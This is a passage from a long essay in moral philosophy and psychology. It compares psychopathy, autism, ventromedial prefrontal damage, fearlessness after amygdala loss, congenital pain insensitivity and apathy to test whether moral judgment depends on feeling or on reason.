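A sentimentalist can reply that three-year-olds distinguish hitting from breaches of convention, even though they reason much less well than adult prisoners. If poor reasoning prevented moral judgment, small children should be worse at it than psychopaths. This is an objection to the claim that telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention requires good reasoning, but not to Maibom's explanation of why people do what they know to be wrong, because three-year-olds aren't especially good at resisting temptation either.

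People who feel little fear of punishment tend to make poor decisions. This doesn't clearly favor either side, because a rationalist can count fear as part of good reasoning and a sentimentalist can point out that fear is an emotion. Maibom now thinks that neither theory, as Hume's and Kant's followers usually state it, fits what psychologists know about decisions. But the older debate continues, and in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) defends a foundational role for reasoning in moral thought and action, against what he sees as a fashion for emphasizing emotion.

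### Kennett's comparison with autism

The best-known rationalist reply, Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), disputes step 4. Kennett observed that writers on autism also describe a lack of empathy, yet autistic people do not seem to share the psychopath's amoralism. She argued that if both groups lack empathy and only one is amoral, the lack of empathy cannot explain the amoralism. She thought the difference was "reverence for reason", a concern to find out what one ought to do and then to do it.

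Kennett relied partly on autistic people's accounts of themselves. Temple Grandin, an American animal scientist, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she had built up a mental library of how people behave in different circumstances. She replayed the scenes like videotapes until she could predict what someone would do. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described having to develop "a separate translation code for every person I meet". When someone was sobbing hysterically, Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know that the person needed to be touched. Kennett saw this as an explicit concern to do the right thing, whatever that might be.

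Even if both groups had no empathy at all, her conclusion about psychopaths would not follow. The other group might reach morality by a route that psychopaths don't have, in which case a lack of empathy could still explain psychopaths' moral failings. Similarly, if two neighbours have no car and one cycles to work on time, the lack of a car can still explain why the other is late every day, because he would be on time if he had one.

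The philosopher Deborah Barnbaum started from the same description of autism and reached a different conclusion. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), she reasons that moral agency requires empathy and that autistic people have too little of it, so they are not full moral agents. The article, whose author writes as an autistic person, rejects this and argues that the failure of empathy is mutual, since non-autistic people also misread autistic people. Anyone who thinks autistic people can be fully conscientious has to reject one of Barnbaum's premises. Kennett rejected the claim that moral agency requires empathy, but the evidence gives more reason to doubt that autistic people lack empathy.

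### Do autistic people lack empathy?

Bollard describes an experiment in which autistic adults were worse than others at identifying what people in photographs were feeling. When the researchers told them what the people were feeling, their emotional reactions were about as strong as everyone else's. In another study, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who noticed reacted and offered comfort as often as other children.

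Grandin's behaviour with Sacks followed the same pattern. She did not see that he was tired and thirsty after a long journey, so she offered him nothing to drink. But she was deeply affected when he told her about a young man with Tourette's syndrome who had gouged out his own eyes. Sinclair described the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

Results from the moral/conventional task are similar. In 1996 Blair gave it to a small group of autistic children, some of whom could not yet work out that another person might hold a false belief. The children still judged moral transgressions differently from conventional ones. His theory predicts this, because a child can be upset by crying without any idea of what the crying person believes. The result also counts against David Shoemaker's suggestion, quoted in a presentation at Autscape, a conference run by and for autistic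 people, that autistic people may be less concerned with doing right than with keeping to whatever rules they have been taught. Adults teach children not to hit and not to talk in class, and a child who only wanted to obey would have no reason to treat the two rules differently.

Some autistic people respond less to others' feelings, but autism may not be the cause. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, compared with roughly one in twenty other people. If people with alexithymia averaged 40 on a test of affective empathy and people without it averaged 60, whether or not they were autistic, the autistic group would average 50 and the other group 59. A psychologist who ignored alexithymia would report that autism reduces empathy, although in this example it has no effect. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues found a similar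 pattern when they scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful shocks. People with more alexithymia had weaker responses in the insula, and autism made no further difference.

Kennett's counterexamples therefore probably have the kind of empathy that sentimentalists care about. Conscientious autistic people with severe alexithymia would be better counterexamples, though even they might feel distress on another's behalf without being able to name it.

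### The other half of the contrast

Bollard concludes that autism and psychopathy are opposites, because autistic people have trouble reading minds but share others' feelings, while psychopathic people read minds well but don't share feelings. The evidence supports her view of autism better than her view of psychopathy. People with psychopathic traits are on average slightly worse than others at reading minds, and most tests of their empathy have found no difference.

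The experiments Bollard cites also compare each group with ordinary people, not with each other, so they cannot show that each group does worse than the other on a different test. In 2010 Alice Jones, Essi Viding and colleagues gave the same tests to autistic boys and boys with psychopathic tendencies. The boys with psychopathic tendencies said they cared less about hurting others, and the autistic boys had more trouble working out what others were thinking. These results support Bollard, though the finding about caring relies on the boys' own reports.

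### What moves a conscientious person?

Bollard also doubts that Grandin and Sinclair show reverence for reason. Grandin uses her library to predict what people are likely to do, which could serve many purposes. Sinclair may have comforted the sobbing person out of a wish to do what is right, whatever that is, or out of a wish to do what people normally do, since many autistic people try hard to fit in. Or Sinclair may have felt for the person and wanted to help. The story fits all three motives equally well, but only the wish to do right would count as acting from duty in Kant's sense.

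Bollard then tries to give feeling a place in Kant's own theory. Kant thought we should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the painful sympathy we feel there can move us when the thought of duty alone might not. On Bollard's reading, people recognize through affective empathy that a situation calls for moral thought, so a psychopath without it would never notice that he had a duty to consider. This seems too strong, because in a brain-imaging study she cites, psychopathic people correctly picked out pictures of moral violations, although their emotional responses were unusual. They may instead lack a reason to care about the violations they notice, in which case people need feeling for more than recognizing moral situations.

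The philosopher Victoria McGeer rejects the choice between empathy and reason. In *Varieties of moral agency* (2008), she proposes that moral concern has several sources: compassion for others, an interest in social position and the rules that go with it, and a need to find order and meaning in the world. Most people draw on all of these. She thinks autistic people may draw especially on the need for order, which can make unfairness or a broken rule hard to bear. On her account, this need is itself a passion, so an autistic person who reasons carefully about duty is not moved by reason alone.

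McGeer's view explains how the cyclist in the earlier example gets to work. But it may also fit any behaviour, because we can always credit a person with whichever source of moral concern matches what he does. We could test the view by asking what people object to. Someone moved mainly by compassion should object to a cruel act that the rules allow, while someone moved mainly by a love of order should object to a harmless breach of the rules. The autistic children in Blair's study treated hitting as different from breaking a classroom rule, so a love of order can't have been their only source of moral concern.

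Autistic adults' values differ somewhat from other people's, but the difference doesn't look like callousness. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) compared autistic and neurotypical (non-autistic) adults in two samples, 62 people in person and 443 online. The autistic participants gave less support to values that bind groups together, such as loyalty, and reported less envy and less pleasure at others' misfortunes. The more psychopathic prisoners, by contrast, cared less about harm and fairness but no less about loyalty. Weak group loyalty can be useful, because a person who applies the same rule to friends and strangers may be harder to draw into a wrong that everyone around him accepts.

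### Feeling and reason in a single judgment

Feeling and reason may also do different jobs within one judgment. Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, describe a man on a swing who hits someone standing behind him. In their model, the victim's pain upsets an onlooker and turns her against the man who caused it. She also works out what he intended. If he didn't know anyone was there, she has to hold back her first reaction to excuse him. If he had deliberately swung at the person and missed, there would be no pain to react to, and she would condemn him for his intention alone.

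The model predicts that onlookers who barely react to a victim's pain will excuse accidental harm too easily, because they have little reaction to hold back. Onlookers who react normally but have trouble working out what the person responsible knew should blame him too much. Psychopathic offenders did excuse accidental harm more readily than other offenders. In 2011 Joseph Moran, Liane Young and colleagues found that autistic adults tended to blame people more for accidents than non-autistic adults did. These were separate studies with different control groups, but together they suggest that people ordinarily judge accidents using both a response to suffering and an understanding of minds, although someone could reach the same judgment in another way.

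### Is there a moral faculty to lose?

Sackris thinks researchers have been looking for damage to a separate capacity for moral judgment that nobody has. He argues that psychopathic people could lose their moral judgment and keep the rest of their reasoning only if some brain system or set of emotions served moral judgment and nothing else. The research he reviews has not found one. He cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who compares the brain to a camera with automatic and manual settings. We have fast emotional reactions and slow deliberate reasoning, and we use both on moral questions as on any others. Sackris concludes that nobody should be able to lose only their moral judgment.

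He makes a similar case about emotion. According to one theory, people make many everyday choices by asking themselves how they feel about the options. If so, a man with weak emotions should have trouble choosing his lunch or his clothes, as well as with morality. Such a man should also be unlikely to be impulsive or promiscuous, though both traits are on Hare's psychopathy checklist.

But a person can fail at one kind of task without having lost a special faculty for it. Nobody has a faculty for picking ripe tomatoes, but a colour-blind man may be bad at it because it requires colour information that most of his other tasks do not. Judging cruelty could similarly depend on a response to other people's distress, which also helps people comfort their friends and follow films. A man without that response could judge cruelty badly and still choose his lunch well, because choosing lunch depends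 only on his own hunger.

Sackris describes a 1997 experiment in which Blair and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men and measured how much their skin responded. The men responded less than others to crying faces, but normally to threatening pictures. The study was small, but if its findings are right, not all of the men's emotions were weak.

Sackris's argument counts against a general moral blindness. If a person's deficit is in responding to others' distress, they should have the most trouble with judgments about harm and little with judgments about loyalty or broken promises. Researchers would then do better to ask which moral judgments depend on which feelings than whether morality as a whole depends on feeling.

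### Which claims the comparison can test

Neither group can show whether feeling is an essential part of moral judgment itself. Prinz could say that an autistic woman who judged well without empathy was judging through anger or guilt, and that a psychopathic man who gave the usual answers without any emotion was not making moral judgments. Unusual people also cannot show what is typical of the species, though they can suggest what to look for in everyone else.

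The comparison is most useful for claims about development, because both conditions begin early in life. Blair's study of autistic children is good evidence that a child can learn to tell moral from conventional wrongs without an ordinary ability to infer what others are thinking. It doesn't show that a child can do so without affective empathy, because autistic people mostly have it. Psychopathic adults sort the two kinds of wrong about as well as other adults, but this doesn't show that people can learn the distinction without affective empathy either, because most psychopathic adults seem to have some, and a little may be enough.

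To find out whether people need feeling each time they make a moral judgment or only while they learn how, we need to study people who grew up with ordinary feelings and lost them as adults. If someone has felt little for others since childhood and judges badly, either explanation could be true.

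## What remains when feeling, fear, pain or drive is missing?

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described E.V.R., a man who had grown up with ordinary feelings and lost many of them as an adult. He was an accountant with a wife and children when surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. The damage included the ventromedial frontal cortex on both sides. He still scored far above average on intelligence tests, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a business with a disreputable partner and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. People who have lost fear, pain or drive, or never had them, also keep much of what the missing motive seemed to support.

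### Good answers and bad decisions

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had forgotten how social life works. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward situations, predict the consequences of an action, and resolve Kohlberg-style moral dilemmas. He did as well as other people or better. Damasio later recalled that after listing a set of options, E.V.R. said he still wouldn't know what to do.

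Damasio thought that past experience normally attaches a faint bodily reaction to each option that steers people away from bad ones before they reason about them. His group tested this in 1994 with four decks of cards. In two decks, every card paid $100, but penalties came to $1,250 per ten cards, a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card paid $50 and penalties came to $250 per ten cards, a net gain of $250. Most people gradually came to prefer the $50 decks, but patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the $100 decks.

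The bad decks begin with wins, though, so players have to unlearn a good first impression. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. The patients could evidently learn from losses, and their trouble with the original order resembles that of the psychopathic men who kept playing Newman's card game after they had started losing.

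The injury changes moral answers less than we might expect. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared responses to 50 scenarios from six people whose brains were damaged on both sides of this region in adulthood, twelve people with other brain injuries and twelve healthy people. A psychologist used interviews and relatives' reports to rate the loss of empathy in the first group, and judged it severe in five people and moderate in one.

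Thirteen of the scenarios were hard personal dilemmas, such as smothering a baby to save several people. On these, the patients' odds of agreeing to kill were about 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 30% chance of agreeing to one of them, a patient's chance would be about 67%. But all six patients refused every time in the eight easy scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it.

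Healthy people found the easy scenarios about as upsetting as the hard ones. If revulsion alone stopped people from agreeing, the patients should have agreed more often to both. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they already knew, against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. These rules conflict only in the hard scenarios, where most people's feelings decide which rule they follow. The six patients are therefore fairly similar to the invented teacher who lost her empathy at forty and still judged cruelty wrong.

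Like the Dutch offenders, these patients were answering hypothetical questions. The results are less clear when real money is involved. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that weak emotion can't easily explain both their hypothetical answers and their angry refusals in the ultimatum game, though Koenigs and his colleagues think the patients are emotionally flat except when someone provokes them. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* used a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Patients returned an average of €4.10, compared with €5.72 for healthy people. People with other brain injuries returned €4.97, which did not differ reliably from either.

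### Roskies against internalism

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. She claimed that they make moral judgments as other people do, but that these judgments no longer motivate them. As evidence she cited their conduct and the lack of a skin-conductance response when they see disturbing pictures.

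Patients like E.V.R. make better counterexamples than psychopaths do. Michael Smith's comparison with a woman blind from birth does not fit them, because they are more like someone who goes blind at forty and still knows what "red" means. E.V.R. had used moral words competently for decades before his surgery, and it would be odd to say that he then lost their meaning but kept the rest of his vocabulary.

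Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine answered Roskies in 2008. They argued that internalism concerns a person's judgment, made in the situation, that he himself ought to do something now. Saver and Damasio had tested E.V.R.'s judgments about imaginary people's problems. E.V.R., who couldn't decide between restaurants, may never have reached the judgment "I ought to go home to my wife" when it mattered, in which case there was no judgment that failed to motivate him. Kennett and Fine also doubted that sweating measures motivation. In an earlier experiment by Damasio's group, the patients had shown skin responses when they had to comment on the pictures instead of just looking at them.

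This is a good reply to the evidence Roskies had, but it could become as circular as arguing that psychopaths don't make moral judgments because they are unmoved. Researchers could avoid this by asking patients, as they act, what they think they ought to do. If a patient breaking a promise agreed that he ought to keep it, and showed no reluctance by any measure, Kennett and Fine could no longer say that the judgment was missing. Nobody seems to have done this. The patients' refusals in the easy scenarios also suggest that they still have some reluctance to do wrong, at least when they imagine it.

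Roskies thought Smith's version of internalism, which covers only rational people, was too weak to be interesting, because its defenders could blame any failure of motivation on irrationality. But there is independent evidence that E.V.R. was irrational, because he was as unable to act on his judgments about lunch as on his moral ones.

### The same injury in childhood

Steven Anderson, Damasio and others reported in 1999 on two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were sixteen months old. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes them as lacking empathy and behaving amorally when researchers saw them, at ages 20 and 23. Like E.V.R., they had normal basic abilities and ruined their own prospects, but unlike him they also reasoned badly about moral problems, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

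In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared people injured during development with people injured as adults. Those injured early were more willing to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Like Koenigs's patients, those injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as other people did. A group of people with psychopathy showed the same self-serving pattern as those injured early.

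We should expect these results if people need feeling to acquire moral concern but can keep much of that concern afterwards without feeling. But there is a rival explanation. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain need working connections with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to develop normally, so an early injury may in effect damage a much larger area. The region also helps people learn from all kinds of consequences. A child who couldn't learn from being told off, or from losing a friend, might end up with an immature morality even if she had plenty of sympathy.

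Psychopathic adults complicate the developmental claim. Most of them have presumably felt less than others since childhood, yet they tell right from wrong about as well as other people. Perhaps a little feeling is enough to learn the difference, but more is needed to give other people's interests weight against one's own. That would fit both groups, but it is a guess made after seeing the results.

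The two groups also differ in how they judge accidents. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the person's intention. Psychopathic offenders did something closer to the opposite when they excused people for accidental harm. The impairment in psychopathy is therefore unlikely to be simply a mild form of E.V.R.'s injury.

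### A woman without fear

The best-known study of missing fear concerns S.M., an American woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed both her amygdalae. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her. She had told the researchers for years that she hated and avoided snakes. Yet in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes and asked fifteen times whether she could touch a larger one, although the shop assistant kept warning her that it might bite. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10.

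They then took her through a haunted house at Halloween with five women she didn't know. She led the way, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and poked one in the head, which frightened the actor. Horror films entertained her. She said most people would find them scary, so she understood what fear is and when to expect it.

For three months she also carried an electronic diary that prompted her at random moments to rate 50 emotion words. She sometimes reported anger, sadness, happiness and disgust. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that her deficit is mainly confined to fear. But "guilty" and "ashamed" were among the six words she consistently rated at the lowest level. We can't tell whether that is unusual without diaries from healthy people.

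S.M.'s fearlessness has put her in serious danger. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and a violent attack at home nearly killed her. She has trouble noticing threats and learning to avoid them. Knowing that a place is dangerous apparently doesn't keep her away the way fear would.

She has no criminal convictions, and according to Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026), she once gave her only coat and scarf to a homeless man in midwinter. Lykken and others attributed psychopathy to a lack of fear. Her case suggests that fearlessness is not enough to make someone callous, though it could still contribute in a person who also cares little about others.

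Even S.M. has not lost fear entirely. Feinstein's group predicted that a threat from inside the body might still frighten her, because the signal would not have to pass through the amygdala. In 2013 they reported that she and two other women with the same kind of damage all panicked when they inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. S.M. lacks the usual route from seeing something dangerous to being afraid of it.

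### Generous, selfish or rigid?

When the neuroscientist Jack van Honk and his colleagues began studying people with Urbach-Wiethe disease in South Africa, they found heightened fear and high rates of anxiety, although they had expected the patients to resemble S.M. Brain scans suggested that this was because the disease had damaged only the basolateral part of their amygdala, which in rats helps to weigh outcomes, and had spared the central-medial part, which drives quick defensive reactions such as freezing.

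The researchers have since given a handful of these patients games and dilemmas. In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, the psychologist Tobias Kalenscher attributes several of the results to habits that the patients may have formed in childhood and never revised.

| Task | Patients compared with healthy people | Suggested habit |
|---|---|---|
| Investing money with a stranger | Sent nearly twice as much | Assume that others are trustworthy |
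| Killing one person to save several | Almost never agreed | Never harm anyone |
| Dividing money with people they knew more or less well | Kept more, especially from distant people | Keep as much as possible, except from those closest |
| Squeezing a handle to earn money for others | Squeezed as hard for strangers as for loved ones | (unpublished) |

The patients do not seem to have invested naively. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (2013), van Honk's group reported that the patients neither expected higher returns than other people did nor found the strangers more trustworthy. Their risk-taking was also ordinary when no other person was involved. These findings fit poorly with the habit in the table, because someone who assumes that others will repay her should expect more money back.

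*Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) compared five patients with eleven healthy people from the same part of South Africa, using the dilemmas from Koenigs's study. All eleven healthy people would flip the switch to divert the runaway trolley, and none of the patients would. Nor would the patients sacrifice one person in testing a vaccine that would save millions. Across all the sacrificial dilemmas, the patients said yes about 61 percentage points less often than the healthy people.

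van Honk and colleagues conclude that the patients judge the act by itself and can't bring its consequences to bear on the decision. But four of the five explained afterwards that they understood the consequences and could not go through with the killing because it was too upsetting or painful. On that account they may weigh outcomes normally and feel an unusually strong aversion on the other side. The patients' answers are also less strange than the word "breakdown" suggests. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who made the trolley problem famous, eventually decided that a bystander may not flip the switch.

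The patients don't refuse every trade-off of this kind. More than half would encourage people to take a vaccine that protects many but makes a few ill. In that case, nobody picks out a victim, and people can choose whether to take the vaccine.

The 2022 paper speculated that these patients do not routinely put themselves before others. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) had five patients and sixteen healthy people divide money with eight others, ranging from the person they were closest to to a stranger. The patients shared less overall, and their sharing fell more steeply with social distance. One patient gave little even to her closest friend. This pattern is the opposite of that seen in the kidney donors, whose generosity fell unusually slowly.

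Taken alone, the first two rows of the table make the patients look saintly, while the third makes them look selfish. Kalenscher thinks they have trouble weighing their own interests against other people's, so they fall back on whichever habit the situation triggers. That may be right, but an explanation that names a new habit for each new result is hard to refute. The handle-squeezing experiment would have been a stronger test if the researchers had published a prediction beforehand. Elizabeth Phelps, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Nautilus she found the larger theory intriguing but not yet fully convincing.

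### Caring about pain without having felt it

Some theories of empathy hold that we understand another person's pain by faintly re-enacting our own. People born unable to feel pain have none to re-enact. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues asked twelve of them to judge how much pain other people were in. The twelve rated injuries from descriptions much as other people did, and they recognised pain in faces. But when they watched video clips of accidents with no sign of pain in the victim's face or voice, they rated the pain lower than other people did and found the clips less unpleasant.

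Patients who described themselves as more empathic also gave higher ratings, a link that Danziger's group did not find in people who feel pain. People who have felt pain can apparently estimate it from memory however empathic they are, but the patients have to imagine it, and the more empathic ones do this better.

Brain scans support this. *Walking a fine line* describes a study by Danziger's group in which the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded to other people's pain in these patients as they did in people without the condition. Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Pain suffering and the self* suggests that thinking about what someone is going through can distress a person who feels none of the same sensation.

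So people can care about others' physical pain without having felt it themselves. They may still need to have suffered in some other way. People who feel no physical pain still know grief, fear and disappointment, and may draw on those.

Pain also protects the person who feels it, and knowing that injuries are dangerous is a poor replacement. Miss C., a Canadian student described in the medical literature, was intelligent and had that knowledge. But she never felt the discomfort that makes other people shift their weight when standing or turn over in their sleep, and she damaged her joints so badly that she died of the resulting infections at 29.

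### Pain that does not bother anyone

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain injury, say that they feel pain but do not mind it. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who told them that pricks hurt but still held out her hand for more. Later patients have smiled or laughed while doctors pinched them.

The Serbian philosopher Nikola Grahek thought such patients show that pain has two components that normally occur together. One is the sensation, with its location and intensity, and the other is its unpleasantness, along with the urge to make it stop. On his account, the patients have only the sensation, which is inert and gives them no reason to do anything. If he is right, a person could know exactly where a pain is and how sharp it is without knowing why anybody should mind it.

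The philosopher Colin Klein objected that the patients have lost something more general. Many of them also fail to flinch when someone swings a hammer at them or makes threatening gestures, though no pain is involved. He proposed that they no longer care about their bodies in the ordinary way. In his view, a pain is like an order to protect part of the body, and asymbolic patients still receive the order but no longer recognise its authority, so the sensation itself may be unchanged.

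If Klein is right, the patients should also be unmoved by itching, choking and other signs of bodily trouble, while still minding an insult or the loss of their savings. Grahek's account allows a patient to be indifferent to pain alone. The patients' lack of reaction to threats favours Klein, but Grahek's account could also accommodate it, since an injury could easily damage two neighbouring systems, one for the unpleasantness of pain and one for defending the body.

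Doctors have usually found damage to the insula in patients with asymbolia. But in 2016 Feinstein and others reported on a man who had lost almost all of his insula on both sides, along with most of two other regions often linked to the unpleasantness of pain. He still felt pain and plainly disliked it. So the cause of asymbolia is less certain than philosophers writing about it tend to suggest.

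### Wanting nothing until someone asks

After damage deep in the brain, some people lose their drive, a condition known as loss of psychic self-activation. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes it as an almost complete absence of initiative, speech and spontaneous thought. Patients report that their minds are empty. They can move, talk and think for a while if someone prompts them, and some have no other mental impairment. Most patients do not recover their initiative in the following years.

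These patients are the reverse of E.V.R., who started many things and chose badly among them. They also show how little we can conclude about someone's values from what he fails to do. Indifference is a poor explanation for a father never phoning his daughter if he calls her as soon as a nurse suggests it and is pleased to hear her voice. But if he would call a stranger just as readily when asked, his compliance is not evidence that he cares about her.

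Doctors disagree about how much feeling the patients keep. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois distinguished this kind of apathy from others in which people stop responding emotionally or can't plan. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* explains that, on their account, the patient still registers a situation's emotional meaning, though the prospect of a reward no longer sets off the behaviour that would obtain it. But descriptions of the syndrome also include a loss of interest in things that used to matter, and an emotional flatness that could be real or a failure to show feeling.

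*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff et al., 2013) describes a man who became profoundly apathetic after small strokes on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures that help to start and select actions. In tasks that rewarded eye movements, the prospect of a reward had little effect on him. Drugs that act on the dopamine system restored some of the effect, and he became more motivated and sociable. This suggests that at least some of his values had survived without influencing what he did, since the drugs presumably did not create them anew with each dose.

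The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking" a reward, which is the pleasure of having it, from "wanting" it, which is the motivation to get it. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain will starve even with food beside them. When an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths, they lick their lips just as other rats do. Berridge concluded that they still like the sugar but no longer want it. The opposite can happen in addiction, when someone wants a drug more and more while enjoying it less and less.

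The apathetic man fits this distinction fairly well, since a dopamine drug brought back his interest in rewards. But Berridge's "wanting" has a narrow, technical meaning, a pull towards something seen or imagined. It doesn't include a considered wish to be a better father, which a patient might keep without that pull. We also infer the rats' pleasure from their faces, but we can ask human patients about theirs.

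### The weight a few patients can bear

People with any of these conditions can often describe the value that does not motivate them. S.M. could say which films were frightening, Miss C. knew that injuries were dangerous, and E.V.R. could list the sensible courses of action. Their knowledge did not replace the missing motive, partly because motives work automatically. Discomfort, for example, makes people turn over in bed without having to remember to. Knowledge affects what people do only if they recall it at the right moment and it outweighs competing motives.

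Prompting sometimes helps, as it did in the experiments where psychopathic men tried to empathise. The apathetic patients act when someone asks them to, and E.V.R.'s fellow patients responded to pictures when they had to talk about them. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that S.M. recognised fear in faces normally once they told her to look at the eyes. Researchers may therefore miss most of the deficit when they test patients in a laboratory, where someone is always prompting them.

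There are very few of these patients. Even when all five members of a group behave the same way, the true share among everyone with that injury could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate five out of five would happen by chance about one time in twenty. New experiments on the same five people don't solve this. If one of them was unusually generous before the disease took hold, she will be generous in every study, and researchers will keep mistaking her temperament for an effect of the damage. There is at least a record of what E.V.R. was like before his brain damage, but nobody can say what S.M. or Miss C. would have been like without their conditions.

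S.M. and the South Africans show that a single case can badly mislead. Scientists concluded from S.M. that losing the amygdala removes fear. The South Africans have the same disease, but if scientists had studied only them, they would have concluded that damaging the amygdala increases fear. Comparing the cases revealed that the location of the damage within the amygdala mattered.

Unusual moral answers can also come from losing something that is not a moral motive. The hippocampus is best known for its role in memory. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with damage there refused to sacrifice one person for several more often than healthy people did, much as van Honk's patients had. Other groups have found no such change, or the reverse in some patients. If an injury to memory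 can make someone look more principled, a change in moral answers after an injury to the amygdala or the frontal lobes is not enough to show that the patient has gained or lost concern for anyone.

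## Is psychopathy a disorder or a normal human variant?

Surgeons removed part of E.V.R.'s brain and a disease destroyed S.M.'s amygdalae, so we know both lost something. Nobody has found a comparable injury in psychopathy. Psychopathy may come from a fault in a mechanism that works in other people, but some researchers think evolution produced callous people as a second kind of healthy human being, and others think callous people are at the far end of a range of callousness that includes everyone.

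Whether psychopathy is a disorder affects claims about what is typical of humans. If it is a disorder, it doesn't count against the claim that humans care about one another, just as blindness doesn't count against the claim that humans see. If natural selection preserved callousness because it helped some people reproduce, then concern for others would be normal for most people and its absence normal for a few, much as blood groups vary among healthy people. The answer doesn't affect whether moral judgment requires concern for others, because someone who made moral judgments without it would be a counterexample whether ill or healthy.

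### Why people share a design

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, gave a general argument against there being several kinds of human mind. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection established because it helped its bearers or their relatives reproduce. Complex adaptations, such as the female reproductive system, need hundreds or thousands of genes, and each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried those for male organs, their children would inherit only part of each set. Instead, both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both kinds of organs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them.

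Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, used the same argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and one person in ten has each of them. The chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each gene would almost never occur with the other five, so it would bring its carriers almost no benefit and would not spread. Yudkowsky concluded that everyone has some version of every complex adaptation, unless a single mutation has disabled it. On this view, psychopathy could result from a mutation that disabled concern for others.

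The example overstates how hard it is for such genes to spread. As a reader commented under the essay, a gene can spread when only 20% of people have the partner gene it needs, provided it is harmless without that partner. If having both genes raised the number of surviving children by 5%, the average benefit to the gene's carriers would be 1%, which is plenty for natural selection. But a gene that spreads this way normally continues until almost everyone has it. The objection therefore helps explain how complex adaptations become universal, but not how a permanent minority could have a complex design of its own.

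Yudkowsky allowed only one real exception, the difference between the sexes. Tooby and Cosmides allowed more, including genetic switches and genes that turn a shared mechanism up or down. For example, everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, while some people inherit a "shorter fuse".

Psychopathy could be an exception of this kind, because callousness may not require any new mental mechanisms. Weaker forms of the fear and concern that everyone has might be enough. The universality argument is therefore evidence against the idea that psychopathy evolved as a separate kind of mind, but it leaves open whether natural selection favoured unusually low fear and concern in some people.

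### Cheating that pays while it is rare

Natural selection usually removes variation, because the more successful version of a gene spreads until everyone has it. But selection can preserve variation when a trait works best while few have it. In an example from Tooby and Cosmides, birds learn to look for the most common colour of moth. While most moths are brown, green ones escape and multiply. Once green becomes common, the birds start looking for green instead, so both colours survive indefinitely.

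In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that cheating persists among people for a similar reason. A liar finds easy victims in a trusting group, but as liars multiply, people grow wary and lying works less well. Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, explain that Mealey described two routes to a life of cheating. Primary psychopaths inherit genes that commit them to it whatever their circumstances. Secondary psychopaths take it up in surroundings where it would have been advantageous, and anyone might do so in a bad enough environment.

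Evolutionary theory gives some reason to prefer the second route. Someone committed from conception to cheating may grow up among people who punish cheats severely, whereas a child who can adjust will do better whether or not cheats are punished severely. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expected evolution to rely on cues from the environment where it could. Ene, Wong and Salali, in *Is it good to be bad?*, likewise describe a theory that psychopathy is a response to early-life stress.

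The evidence does not fit that expectation well. Pullman and colleagues report that a harsh family environment predicts misconduct in children generally, but not in especially callous children, who misbehave whatever their homes are like.

### Hawks and doves

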